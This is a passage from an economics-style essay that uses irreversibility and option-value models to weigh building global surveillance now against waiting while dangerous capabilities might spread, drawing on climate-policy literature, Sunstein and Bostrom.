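If they commit to surveillance now, they are safe in an offense-dominant world. In a defense-dominant world they recover their freedom with probability φ:

value of committing now = 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × [φ × 100 + (1 − φ) × 50] = 50 + 20φ.

The net value of waiting is 20(1 − φ) − 30q, so waiting is better when 1 − φ is greater than 1.5q. When q and φ are both zero, the net value is 20, as it was when surveillance was the only irreversible option.

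Suppose q is 0.4 and φ is 0.2. Waiting is worth 58 and committing now is worth 54, so governments should wait. If better safeguards raised φ to 0.5, committing now would be worth 60, and governments should build the surveillance system now. Supporters of surveillance therefore have a reason to make it easy to abolish, and supporters of waiting have a reason to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. The table gives the net value of waiting for a range of cases.

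| Reversibility of surveillance (φ) | q = 0 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.6 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14 | 8 | 2 | −10 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 10 | 4 | −2 | −14 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 | −2 | −8 | −20 |
| 0.8 | 4 | −2 | −8 | −14 | −26 |
| 1 | 0 | −6 | −12 | −18 | −30 |

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let p be the probability of offense dominance. Let S be the value of surveillance, D the value of decentralized defense when it holds and F its value when it fails. Then

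value of waiting = p[(1 − q)S + qF] + (1 − p)D,

value of committing now = pS + (1 − p)[φD + (1 − φ)S].

Most of this cancels when we subtract. In an offense-dominant world without foreclosure, governments end up with surveillance whether they waited or not. In a defense-dominant world where they would have dismantled the system, they end up free whether they waited or not. Timing matters only if governments would be stuck with surveillance they don't need or without surveillance they do need:

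net value of waiting = (1 − p)(D − S)(1 − φ) − p(S − F)q.

So waiting is better when

(probability of defense dominance) × (loss from needless surveillance) × (1 − φ) > (probability of offense dominance) × (loss from missing surveillance) × q.

This is Bernanke's rule with the terms filled in. The left side is the probability that early commitment proves to be a lasting mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. The right side is the expected loss from delay. In the example both losses are 50, so they cancel, and the figure of 1.5 is the odds in favor of offense dominance, 0.6 to 0.4.

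Strictly speaking, q is the probability of foreclosure if offense dominates, because nobody needs the option that foreclosure removes if defense dominates. Likewise, φ is the probability of dismantling surveillance if defense dominates. These conditional probabilities may differ from the unconditional ones if the two worlds would develop differently. For example, a technology that is very easy to misuse might also be very easy to copy, in which case an average rate of spread across all technologies would understate q.

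At q = 1, foreclosure is certain, so waiting amounts to choosing decentralized defense today, even if governments consider themselves undecided. Both are worth 40. Governments that wait would still learn which world they were in, but in an offense-dominant world they could do nothing about it. If surveillance is also impossible to dismantle, they are in the same position as Abel and colleagues' firm when it can neither sell nor expand. Information is useless on either path, so governments should compare the averages, 50 for surveillance and 40 for decentralized defense.

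Quasi-option value also disappears at q = 1. If governments waited, learned nothing about offense and defense, and then built surveillance if they still could, they would get 50(1 − q) + 40q, or 50 − 10q. Learning raises this to 70 − 30q, so quasi-option value is 20(1 − q). It shrinks as foreclosure becomes more likely, and the net value of waiting falls faster.

At the opposite extreme, φ = 1, governments are certain to dismantle surveillance if they don't need it. Committing now would then keep the choice open. It is worth 70, the same as waiting with no danger of foreclosure, so even a small chance of foreclosure would make committing better than waiting. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a few years of needless surveillance do no harm.

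The answer depends heavily on the probability of offense dominance. If surveillance is impossible to undo, governments should wait as long as q is below about 67 percent when that probability is 0.6, but only if q is below about 11 percent when it is 0.9. In the earlier version of the example, without foreclosure, waiting was also better at 0.9, but only by 5, so a modest risk of foreclosure is enough to remove its advantage.

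Whether to wait also depends on people's values. With a probability of 0.6 and irreversible surveillance, as before, someone who barely minds being watched and values surveillance at 90 should wait only if q is below about 7 percent. Someone who values it at 10 should wait whatever q is, because decentralized defense is already the better choice for them on present evidence. If a third person values surveillance at 50 but considers a failure of decentralized defense so terrible that they value it at −900 instead of 0, the threshold for q falls to about 3.5 percent. An opponent could likewise argue that a needless world monitor would become a permanent tyranny, which would raise the loss on the other side of the rule.

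### Which loss is larger in climate policy

Economists have tried to work out which irreversibility matters more for greenhouse gases. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes a tension between the two. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage is permanent, but also to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment turns out to be a waste of money.

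Pindyck summarizes an earlier model by Kolstad in which one consideration offsets the other. The pollutant never decays, and society learns about the damage between the first and second periods. If pollution control has no sunk cost, faster learning means that society should emit less in the first period, which is Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result applied to the atmosphere. If part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty could justify either higher or lower emissions.

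According to Pommeret and Prieur, the balance in Kolstad's 1996 model depends on parameters such as how quickly the gases decay and how quickly the control equipment wears out. These correspond roughly to q and φ. Delay is harder to undo when the gases last a long time, and action is harder to undo when the equipment does.

When Kolstad simulated a growing economy with the same two irreversibilities, he found that they justified weaker controls and higher emissions. Pollution is irreversible in his simulations because emissions can't go below zero, so society can't quickly remove gases it regrets having released. This limit had no effect, because even after bad news society did not want to cut emissions below zero. The paper *Option values and the timing of climate policy* shows that, in general, the irreversibility of climate change gives early action an option value only if there is some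 chance that society will run into the limit.

Other models often favor waiting too. Sims writes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the economic irreversibility is often larger than the environmental one. Pommeret and Prieur dispute the usual conclusion. In their model, if pollution control is cheap, it is optimal to accept more pollution than if nothing were irreversible, because society can count on adopting a policy later. If control is expensive, that prospect is worth less, and society should pollute less from the start. When calibrated, their model favors lower pollution. Saphores and Carr find in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect* that when uncertainty is small, the tension between the two irreversibilities has no simple effect in either direction.

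This record is weak evidence that governments should wait before building global surveillance. In Kolstad's simulations, sunk costs dominated because past pollution never prevented society from doing what it later wanted. Past proliferation could prevent that, so the climate result does not carry over to surveillance, even though the two problems have the same structure.

### How far proliferation resembles pollution

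Pollution in Pindyck's model builds up steadily, by 300,000 tons for each year of delay, but proliferation can increase suddenly. A method for making a pathogen might stay inside ten laboratories for years and then reach anyone with an internet connection after one leak. The amount of proliferation so far may therefore be a poor guide to how much more delay is safe.

Pollutants also decay, whereas written instructions last as long as someone keeps a copy. But the instructions can become less dangerous. If researchers develop a cheap vaccine, for example, instructions for making a pathogen become much less useful to an attacker. In a defense-dominant world, protective technology eventually reduces the danger as natural decay does for a pollutant, but in an offense-dominant world nothing does this, so the stock of dangerous knowledge only grows.

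A more basic difference is that pollution in Pindyck's model never disables the policy. Scrubbers work as well after ten years of emissions as they would have on the first day, whereas foreclosure makes surveillance useless. Pindyck's opportunity benefit measures harm that accumulates during a delay, which here would be the attacks that surveillance could have stopped in those ten years. The running example leaves out such attacks. Its q measures the loss of a later choice, so it is closer to the limits on future expansion in Abel and colleagues' model.

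Some climate models do include sudden events. Pindyck describes one by Urvashi Narain and Anthony Fisher in which a catastrophe can strike at any time and permanently reduce human welfare to zero. The catastrophe becomes more likely as the pollutant accumulates, so society can lower the risk by spending on pollution control. Pindyck thinks this kind of uncertainty has a very limited effect because it works like a higher discount rate. People who may not survive to enjoy the future give it less weight. A higher discount rate does not capture the harm from foreclosure, which comes only from removing a response that people may later need. Foreclosure causes no harm on the day it happens, and in a defense-dominant world it never causes any.

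Sims offers a closer comparison, the possible invasion of Lake Michigan by Asian carp. If a few fish get through, they could establish a population that nobody can remove. Sims models both the cost of committing to a policy and an avoidable tipping point that triggers irreversible damage. He considers two ways of reaching that point, by crossing a critical threshold or through a random event.

Foreclosure could happen by crossing a threshold or through a leak. The threshold might be the largest number of people with a capability that a monitoring system can follow. If governments knew that number and could count the people, they could wait safely until they came near it. A leak is more like a random event, and governments could not see it approaching. The danger begins on the first day of the wait, and a decade without a leak may mean only that governments were lucky. The number q covers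 both cases, so it is enough for comparing a ten-year wait with immediate commitment, but it doesn't show whether governments would see foreclosure coming in time to change their minds.

### Irreversible harm on both sides of a choice

Many laws and treaties treat irreversible harm as a special reason for precaution. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) sees some merit in this idea but finds it harder to apply than it looks. He points out that there may be irreversible losses on all sides, so we are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility." Cutting the use of fossil fuels may lead countries to build more nuclear plants, which carry irreversible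 risks of their own, and the money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered either.

Sunstein applies this to an argument by the judge Richard Posner, who compares modest emissions cuts to buying an option, since they would make it cheaper to slow global warming later. Sunstein calls the argument correct and important but says Posner neglects the sunk cost of the cuts. In Sunstein's view, waiting to learn makes sense only if very little is lost by deferring action, and he still thinks there is good reason to believe that the irreversible losses from climate change justify the irreversible costs of reducing emissions. He reaches this judgment by comparing the likelihood and size of the losses on each side, as the rule for q and φ requires.

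Precaution can support either side of the surveillance debate if it considers only one of the risks. Opponents can argue against building a system of control that might be impossible to dismantle, and supporters can argue against letting a weapon spread that might be impossible to recall. Each argument is reasonable alone, but together they rule out both building surveillance and waiting. Sunstein makes this objection to precaution in general in *Paralyzing Principle*, where he argues that guarding against every risk would forbid every possible step, "including no step at all."

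A loss can be irreversible without being important. Time runs in one direction, so in a sense every decision is irreversible, even the decision to play tennis for an afternoon. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but does not justify special precautions. The rule accounts for this by multiplying the chance that each mistake is permanent by the size of the loss. A high q therefore matters little if surveillance would do little good in an offense-dominant world, and a low φ matters little if life under surveillance would be nearly as good as life without it.

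The rule is more vulnerable to Sunstein's other conception of irreversible harm. He argues that when people mourn the loss of a species, they often mean that it was unique and that no amount of another good could replace it. Someone might say the same about political freedom, or about the lives lost in a catastrophe, and object to placing both on a scale from 0 to 100. Sunstein does not think such goods are infinitely valuable, so people still have to make trade-offs between them. But the numbers for the two losses then depend on a moral judgment, and better forecasts of q and φ would not settle a disagreement about those numbers.

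## What kind of learning makes delay worthwhile

In the running example, governments that wait learn for certain which world they live in, but no real research program can guarantee that. Scientists might test vaccines against every pathogen they know and miss the one an attacker would use, or still disagree after ten years. The value of waiting depends on how often the research gives the right answer, how soon the answer comes, and what people must do to get it.

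### How accurate the news must be

Set q and φ to zero for now, so that waiting never forecloses surveillance and nobody can dismantle surveillance once it exists. Suppose the wait ends with a signal, such as the verdict of a scientific panel, that points to either offense dominance or defense dominance. Let a be its accuracy, the probability that it is right, and assume that a is the same in both worlds. Governments build surveillance if the signal points to offense and rely on decentralized defense if it points to defense. A wrong signal leaves them with failing defenses in an offense-dominant world and with needless surveillance in a defense-dominant one. So

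value of waiting = 0.6 × 50a + 0.4 × [100a + 50(1 − a)] = 20 + 50a.

Building surveillance now is worth 50. A perfect signal makes waiting worth 70, as before, a gain of 20. At 80 percent accuracy the gain is 10, and at 60 percent it is zero. Below 60 percent, governments would do better to ignore the signal and build surveillance anyway.

A signal can be more accurate than a coin flip and still be worthless, because it may not change what governments decide. Governments start out giving defense dominance a probability of 0.4. If a signal with 60 percent accuracy points to defense, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 0.5, where the two options are equally good, so neither possible result gives them a reason to change course. At 80 percent accuracy, a signal pointing to defense raises the probability to 0.73, and they switch.

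When both losses are equal, as they are here, the signal is useful only if its accuracy exceeds the confidence governments already have. If they put the probability of offense dominance at 0.9, the signal must be right more than 90 percent of the time. Modest scientific progress can therefore have no value at first. In the example, raising accuracy from 50 to 60 percent gains nothing, and each further percentage point gains half a unit.

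False reassurance also does more harm than failing to identify a defense-dominant world. The gain from waiting is 20 times the chance that the signal identifies a defense-dominant world, minus 30 times the chance that it gives false reassurance in an offense-dominant one. A cautious panel that identifies defense dominance only half the time but never gives false reassurance is worth 10, as much as a panel that is right 80 percent of the time in both worlds. A panel that always identifies defense dominance but gives false reassurance half the time is worth only 5. For the person in the earlier example who valued a failure of decentralized defense at −900, the chance of false reassurance would have to be below about 3.5 percent for waiting to be worthwhile, even if the signal never missed a defense-dominant world.

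Inaccurate news also makes governments less able to afford a risk of foreclosure. If foreclosure is equally likely in both worlds, then

value of waiting = 20 + 50a + 20q − 50aq.

The term 20q accounts for the fact that foreclosure sometimes benefits governments by stopping them from building surveillance in response to a false alarm. If nobody can dismantle surveillance, the highest q at which governments should wait falls from 67 percent with a perfect signal to 50 percent when the signal is 80 percent accurate and 33 percent when it is 70 percent accurate.

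### How soon the news must come

Passive learning comes from information that arrives with time whatever anyone does. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives a simple model of it, in which a new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster arrives at a constant rate λ, so each year without a disaster lowers the probability μ that one is coming. This probability changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ), which means that after t years without a disaster, the odds of one are multiplied by e^(−λt).

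The same arithmetic applies when researchers search for an attack that no defense could stop. Suppose that in an offense-dominant world they would find one after 20 years on average, so λ is 5 percent a year. The odds of offense dominance start at 0.6 to 0.4 and become even after about eight years without a discovery. After ten years, the probability of offense dominance is 0.48, so governments would then choose decentralized defense.

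Yet a ten-year wait gains only 1.8, because researchers in an offense-dominant world would still have a 61 percent chance of finding nothing in that time. A twenty-year wait would gain 9, but it would also give dangerous capabilities twice as long to spread. If the search took 50 years on average, ten years without a discovery would leave the probability at 0.55. Governments would then build surveillance whether or not researchers found anything, so the wait would gain them nothing.

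We would learn very little about offense and defense from ten years without a discovery if nobody had funded the search, so even this kind of learning depends partly on what people do.

### Learning by doing the irreversible thing

Arrow and Fisher's planner can learn about the land without developing it. In 1984 the economist A. M. Freeman and, independently, J. R. Miller and F. Lad considered a planner who can learn the consequences of development only by developing, so that the prospect of learning is a reason to start developing. Fisher and Hanemann accepted this point as obvious in a 1985 reply. They rejected Freeman's other claim, that quasi-option value need not be positive even when information arrives without development, because he had calculated the net value of waiting and mistaken it for quasi-option value.

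The dispute then became about how often development is the only way to learn. Fisher and Hanemann grant that it probably is in oil exploration, but not in most conservation decisions, where biologists can do their research while the land is still wild. Such research is active learning, because it happens only if someone pays for it. Active learning weakens the case for waiting only if the information comes from the irreversible act itself.

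Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much land a planner needs to develop in order to learn. Freeman assumed that any development reveals everything. If so, the planner could develop a small amount and leave the rest alone. If the information came only after most of the land was developed, the planner would have to commit almost completely in order to learn.

Governments could pilot surveillance in one city to learn how often the software misses a planned attack and how often it accuses innocent people. They would learn much less about whether the operators of a worldwide system would abuse it once no outside power could restrain them, because a city's monitors still answer to courts, voters and neighboring states.

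### Adopting a technology that may prove disastrous

Economists have recently had the same argument about artificial intelligence. Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If there is a disaster, every sector using the new technology is damaged in proportion to the technology's power, and with some probability a sector cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster and the chance of being stuck. Since the chance of a disaster falls with every year without one, the best policy is to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm.

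In their numerical illustration, the initial probability of an eventual disaster is 20 percent and half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. A better technology should spread more slowly because it would also do more damage, and because a short delay matters little when benefits are growing fast. Private firms would adopt too quickly if they bore only part of the damage.

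In this model, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning is passive, meaning that evidence of a disaster arrives at the same speed whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. They concede that early adoption may teach something and may also add to the risk.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption. In its model, a planner chooses how much of a technology to adopt in each of two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share adopted, so there is no learning without adoption. Gans calls this learning by doing and contrasts it with "lab learning," in which the chance of discovery is fixed.

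To see how much the assumption matters, suppose each unit of adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 3. Suppose also that the future counts for 90 percent as much as the present, and that a laboratory has an even chance of detecting harm. A planner who expects no news should adopt fully if the probability of harm is below one-third and otherwise not at all. The table gives the best share to adopt in the first period. The inputs are invented, and the shares come from directly maximizing the expected payoff in Gans's January 2024 draft, because some of the formulas the draft derives from that payoff contain algebra errors.

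| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 100% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 35 percent | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |

A planner who can reverse adoption should adopt everything, even at 35 percent, because learning whether to continue is worth a small expected loss in the first period. If adoption is irreversible, learning by doing leads a planner who would have adopted fully to hold back to avoid being stuck, and one who would have adopted nothing to try some in order to learn from it. Lab learning never favors adoption, because a planner who can get the same information from a laboratory has no reason to take the risk early.

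In the security choice, the potentially disastrous technology could be the dangerous capabilities themselves. Nobody can recall them once they spread, so the irreversible columns apply. Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports holding such capabilities back while laboratory research continues, which is different from putting off a decision about surveillance while they spread. Gans's model gives a reason to release some of them if only use will show whether defenders can cope. The technology could instead be global surveillance, which is also powerful and hard to withdraw. In that case, governments should introduce it gradually, starting where abuse would do the least harm.

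The better assumption depends on what people want to know. Gans argues that laboratory results apply elsewhere when the process under study behaves the same way outside the laboratory, and apply less well when the outcome depends on how people respond. Researchers can measure in a laboratory how many virus particles a mask stops, but they can't establish there whether 60 percent of the public would wear one, as Buterin's imagined response to a pandemic requires.

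A limited trial is a step between laboratory testing and full release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an algorithm at once or test it in a "sandbox," and then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Defenders could similarly stage a mock outbreak in one region, which would test human behavior without giving anyone a weapon. The weakness is that participants know it is an exercise, and no real attacker is trying to get around them.

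### What each kind of world can learn

Decentralized defense gets tested all the time. Criminals probe software every day, and each new disease shows how quickly laboratories can identify a germ and make a vaccine. Global surveillance would largely end these tests, because if monitors stopped nearly every attack in preparation, few would reach the defenses. Companies would then have less reason to keep improving those defenses. The monitors would still learn how many people had tried to commit mass murder, which is evidence about the size of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, but they would not learn whether independent defenders could have stopped those people.

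This affects the value of being able to dismantle surveillance. The running example took for granted that governments would find out if surveillance proved unnecessary. Suppose instead that governments living under surveillance get a signal of accuracy a, and that with probability φ they dismantle the system if it points to defense. Provided that a is at least 0.6,

value of committing now = 50 + φ(50a − 30).

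If the signals are less accurate, they should keep the system, and the value is only 50. Even the best constitutional safeguards then add no value, because nobody ever has good enough grounds to use them.

When q was 0.4 and φ was 0.5, committing now was worth 60 and waiting 58. If governments' signals under surveillance were no better than 60 percent accurate, committing would be worth only 50, and they should wait, assuming they would still learn the truth for certain by waiting. If signals were 80 percent accurate on both paths, committing would be worth 55 and waiting 52. So the argument that surveillance stops people from learning favors waiting only if they would learn substantially more by waiting.

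Learning from attacks is also more dangerous than learning from vaccine trials, because a defense-dominant world and an offense-dominant one may look much alike until someone attempts a devastating attack. An attempt that kills thousands can serve as a warning while governments may still have time to respond, but after one that kills billions it would be too late to use what was learned. Smaller attacks are safer to learn from but may be misleading, since a health system that copes with an ordinary flu could still fail against a pathogen designed to defeat it.

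In the example, learning of the danger only through a fatal catastrophe lowers the value of waiting just as foreclosure does. Suppose that in an offense-dominant world there is a one-in-three chance that the first convincing evidence is the catastrophe itself. Waiting is then worth 60 instead of 70, the same as if q were one-third, even if foreclosure is otherwise impossible. Gans's planner never faces this risk, because in his model the planner can still decide what to do after a harmful technology has done its damage. His case for adopting a technology in order to learn about it is therefore much stronger when people would survive its failure.

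### Choices of degree

The analysis so far has assumed that surveillance is all or nothing, the case in which the irreversibility effect is certain to hold. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, shows that in this case it holds for any improvement in information, however small. He counts one source of information as better than another if everyone who uses it does at least as well as they would with the other, whatever they have to decide.

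Governments can also build a tenth of a surveillance system, or half of one. Let x be the amount they build today, and let J(x, ξ) be the best expected value they can obtain later if their beliefs by then are ξ. The slope of J with respect to x is the marginal future value of today's action, or how much one more unit built today will be worth later. Epstein's theorem concerns the shape of this slope as beliefs vary:

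- If it is convex in beliefs, better information makes it optimal to choose a larger x today.
- If it is concave, better information makes a smaller x optimal.
- If it is neither, better information can move x in either direction, depending on what the information is.

Better information spreads later beliefs more widely around the same average. A wider spread raises the average of a convex function of those beliefs and lowers the average of a concave one. So the prospect of news changes the average value of today's action before anyone knows what the news will be.

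One of Epstein's examples is a planner who can pave farmland for highways but can never restore it. Suppose the last acre the planner keeps will be worth either 10 more as a farm than as a road, or 10 less, with equal probability. Keeping it is worth nothing on average if the planner learns nothing further. If the planner will learn which case holds before deciding again, they can keep the acre in the first case, gaining 10, and pave it in the second, gaining 0, so keeping it today is worth 5 on average. The marginal future value is the larger of zero and the acre's expected advantage as a farm, which is a convex function of that advantage. A planner who expects news should therefore pave less today, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would predict.

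### When the irreversibility effect fails

Epstein's counterexample is a person who divides wealth among three years of spending. Someone who will learn more about investment returns need not spend less now, even though spending is irreversible and the irreversibility effect would therefore lead us to expect less of it.

The prospect of learning more can lead people to save less. Suppose that a saver has 100 and doesn't discount the future. Money saved in the first year earns nothing, and money saved in the second either keeps its value or quadruples, with equal probability. The effect of learning the return before the second year's decision depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person spends more. If it is 0.5, learning raises first-year savings from 76.5 to 76.9. If it is 2, learning lowers them from 64.2 to 63.9. These changes are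 small. Learning lets the saver use money better later, and someone who strongly prefers even spending takes part of that gain in the first year. Epstein shows that the effect changes direction at a relative risk aversion of 1.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich derived a more general condition in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000). If u is the utility of consumption, absolute risk aversion is −u″/u′, and absolute prudence, which measures how strongly uncertainty leads a person to save, is −u‴/u″. For small risks, the prospect of better information justifies consuming less today if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. When relative risk aversion is constant, the condition again requires it to be below 1. Economists commonly assume higher values, so the condition often fails.

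Climate models raise a further difficulty, because the damage from today's emissions depends on how much society emits later. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), Alistair Ulph and David Ulph found that even simple models of warming do not meet Epstein's condition. They offered a different condition under which the prospect of news justifies lower emissions today. It holds when society, without news, would later want negative emissions but could not achieve them. News can then only lead society to emit more later, which makes each ton already in the air more harmful. Kolstad's simulations do not meet this condition either, because the limit on negative emissions never had any effect in them.

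*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that these results are less damaging to the effect than they seemed, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A model can fail them and still show the effect. The paper also questions how economists recognize a flexible choice. Epstein had found that a firm that expects to learn its selling price may buy either more or less machinery, which looked like a failure of the effect. But the flexible choice depends on how well labor can substitute for machines. If it substitutes poorly, a firm with few machines can't expand its output much, so buying more machinery is the flexible choice, while buying less is more flexible if labor substitutes well. In both cases, expecting to learn the price moves the firm toward the choice that lets it produce a wider range of output later.

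They concede the savings example but call it a somewhat special case. In their simulations, learning reduced saving only when people were unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another, whether or not they were averse to risk. If people care about the sum of benefits over time, the effect returns. This is a fair defense of the effect in ordinary investment problems, where analysts do sum benefits over time, but it is less reassuring for anyone who thinks that wealth in one century cannot make up for ruin in another.

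### Which conditions surveillance meets

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers a condition that is easier to apply, which is that the effect holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. In the running example, as before, perfect information is worth 20(1 − q) to governments that wait. It is worth 20φ to governments that have already built surveillance, because they can use it only if they are able to dismantle the system. Learning therefore changes the net value of waiting by

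20(1 − q) − 20φ = 20(1 − φ − q).

Learning favors waiting only if 1 − φ is greater than q, so that surveillance is more likely to be permanent than foreclosure is to happen. Otherwise learning favors building surveillance now. The earlier rule, that governments should wait if 1 − φ exceeds 1.5q, also counts how waiting would compare with building now if nothing were learned. If φ is 0.2 and q is 0.6, for example, learning favors waiting by 4, but waiting would be worse by 6 without learning, so governments should still build surveillance now.

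Epstein's theorem gives the same condition for surveillance built by degrees. If governments later want the last unit they build today, having built it early helps only if foreclosure would have stopped them from adding it, which has probability q. If they later don't want it, having built it hurts only if they can't remove it, which has probability 1 − φ. When 1 − φ is larger than q, bad news about the unit counts for more than good news. The marginal future value is then concave, and governments that expect to learn should build less. When q is larger than 1 − φ, the marginal future value is convex, and they should build more.

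This assumes that governments either remove a unit at no cost or cannot remove it at all. *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (Mäler 2002) considers a project that a planner can always undo at a fixed cost per unit. The marginal future value is then neither convex nor concave, so the effect of better information varies from case to case. Mäler concludes that better information increases small first steps and reduces large ones, but this appears to be reversed. If undoing a step were enormously costly, every first step would count as small in his sense, and by his own analysis of permanent projects, better information should then reduce it.

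The prospect of learning can make a large first step more attractive. Suppose governments build a big system against a temporary danger and expect, on present evidence, to pay for removing much of it later. They might then learn that they should keep it, which would save them the cost of removal.

Mäler also proves that the irreversibility effect holds for choices about how much to do if today's action affects the future only by limiting what people can do later. Surveillance probably doesn't meet this condition. Even a partial system might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, which would change how much danger remains when governments decide again.

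The full system that Bostrom describes is close to an all-or-nothing choice, since a single country outside it could defeat its purpose. The only serious exception to the irreversibility effect for it is foreclosure. Screening the companies that synthesize DNA is more clearly a matter of degree. A legislature could probably repeal screening easily, so φ is high, and screening would stop working once people could make DNA at home, so q may be high too. In that case, expecting to learn more about biological weapons is a reason to start screening now.

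## How waiting becomes a commitment to proliferation

The running example treats q, the probability of foreclosure, as a single number for the whole ten-year wait. Governments that choose to wait also need to know when to stop, which depends on what causes foreclosure, when it is likely to happen and how long a surveillance system takes to build. If they wait past the last date when they could start building and still finish in time, they have in effect chosen decentralized defense.

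### How governments lose the ability to police a capability

A capability can spread without ruling out surveillance. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb four years after the Second World War, and Bostrom notes that without its spies it would have needed only another year or two. But more than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had one. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a state needs to build a bomb, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and a test site. Inspectors can look for most of these. If a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery, they would have had almost nothing to look for, even before anyone had built one.

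Foreclosure is the loss of the ability to police a capability, and it can come before or after the capability becomes widespread. Bostrom's freedom tag would watch people instead of materials, so it might still work even if everyone knew how to make the weapon. He says this would depend on how long an attack takes, how visible the preparations are, and whether monitors could distinguish those preparations from behavior nobody wants to ban.

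Monitoring gets harder as more people gain the capability to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that one in a million of them would try, and that each would try once. If a million people have the capability, monitors should expect one attempt, and they can keep the risk of catastrophe to about 1 percent by catching 99 percent of attempts. If eight billion people have it, monitors should expect 8,000 attempts, and they can miss only one in 800,000 to keep the risk at the same level.

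Copies are also a problem because nobody can be sure of collecting them all. Bostrom adds that a secret is harder to keep when more people know it, because any of them can publish it alone. With enough people, somebody will almost certainly misjudge the danger and publish the secret, a problem he calls the "unilateralist's curse."

Cheaper inputs can remove the signs inspectors look for. Bostrom's example is laser enrichment of uranium. Any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes a weapons program easier to hide, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that.

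Finally, governments that hold the weapon may become strong enough to refuse surveillance. Most of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs wanted nuclear energy put under international control, but they had little say. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, nobody could have forced international control on it without risking nuclear war. A surveillance system that must cover every country faces the same problem, because a government that already has the weapon can use it to keep monitors out.

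### Bostrom's argument about timing

Bostrom doubts that we can wait until a black ball is clearly in view before building anything. During the Cold War, both superpowers lived with the possibility of annihilation at any time. Scrapping most of their nuclear weapons would have greatly reduced the danger and, by his account, saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. They might have tried harder if the risk had been greater, but Bostrom considers that possibility too shaky a basis for the fate of civilization.

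International agreements take a long time even when the stakes are clear. Governments have to hear the case, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. Building a worldwide monitoring system and making it reliable would take many more years.

The warning may be much shorter. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory publishes a paper and, the following week, a blogger seeking readers explains how anyone could use it to commit mass murder. Governments might then have days or hours to respond. He thinks protection might even have to be in place before a clear warning arrives. Some people may deny the danger, and officials may be unable to explain it without teaching others how to cause it. The destruction of a few cities would probably create overwhelming support for surveillance, but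 by then it would be late to start building the system.

The blogger is close to a worst case. Bostrom also allows that a new weapon might at first require rare skills and special equipment, so for several years only people in certain laboratories could make it. Screening those people would reduce the risk and give governments time to prepare something more lasting. Governments also needn't wait for the weapon to learn whether offense or defense dominates. In the running example they learn this from research, which could happen long before anyone makes the critical discovery. Bostrom argues convincingly against waiting for an alarm, but he does not establish that governments should start building today.

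As a middle course, he suggests building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. This would speed up the response to a sudden threat, but it would also create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism," a system of control that a later ruler would only have to switch on. He still thinks a careful project begun in calm times might be less dangerous than one begun in a panic, if it made the panicked one unnecessary.

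### The last safe start date

The last safe start date is the latest time governments can begin building surveillance and still finish before foreclosure. If foreclosure comes in year T and building takes L years, the date is T − L. For example, if foreclosure comes in year 10 and building takes five years, governments must start by year 5.

How much they gain by waiting until then depends on how likely they are to learn the truth in time. Suppose the decisive evidence arrives at a constant rate k of 10 percent a year. The chance of learning by year 5 is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. These figures are invented, like the rest of the running example, whose values stay as before, with surveillance permanent once begun. Governments that learn in time can expect 70, and governments that are still ignorant in year 5 build surveillance and get 50. So

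value of waiting until the last safe start date = 50 + 20(1 − e^(−k(T − L))).

Waiting has a value of 57.9, compared with 50 for committing now. It is the better policy, provided that governments actually start building in year 5 if they have learned nothing by then.

Governments may let the last safe start date pass, because nothing looks different the day after. The weapon hasn't spread, nobody has attacked, and a surveillance system would still work if one existed, so it is easy to ask for another year of research. But if governments pass the date without an answer, they will end up with decentralized defense, which is worth only 40 on average, and anything they learn afterward will come too late to use. The whole policy is then worth 51.8 instead of 57.9. In the earlier rule, q becomes 61 percent, the chance that the answer does not arrive by year 5.

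A longer building time brings the date closer, as the table shows for foreclosure in year 10.

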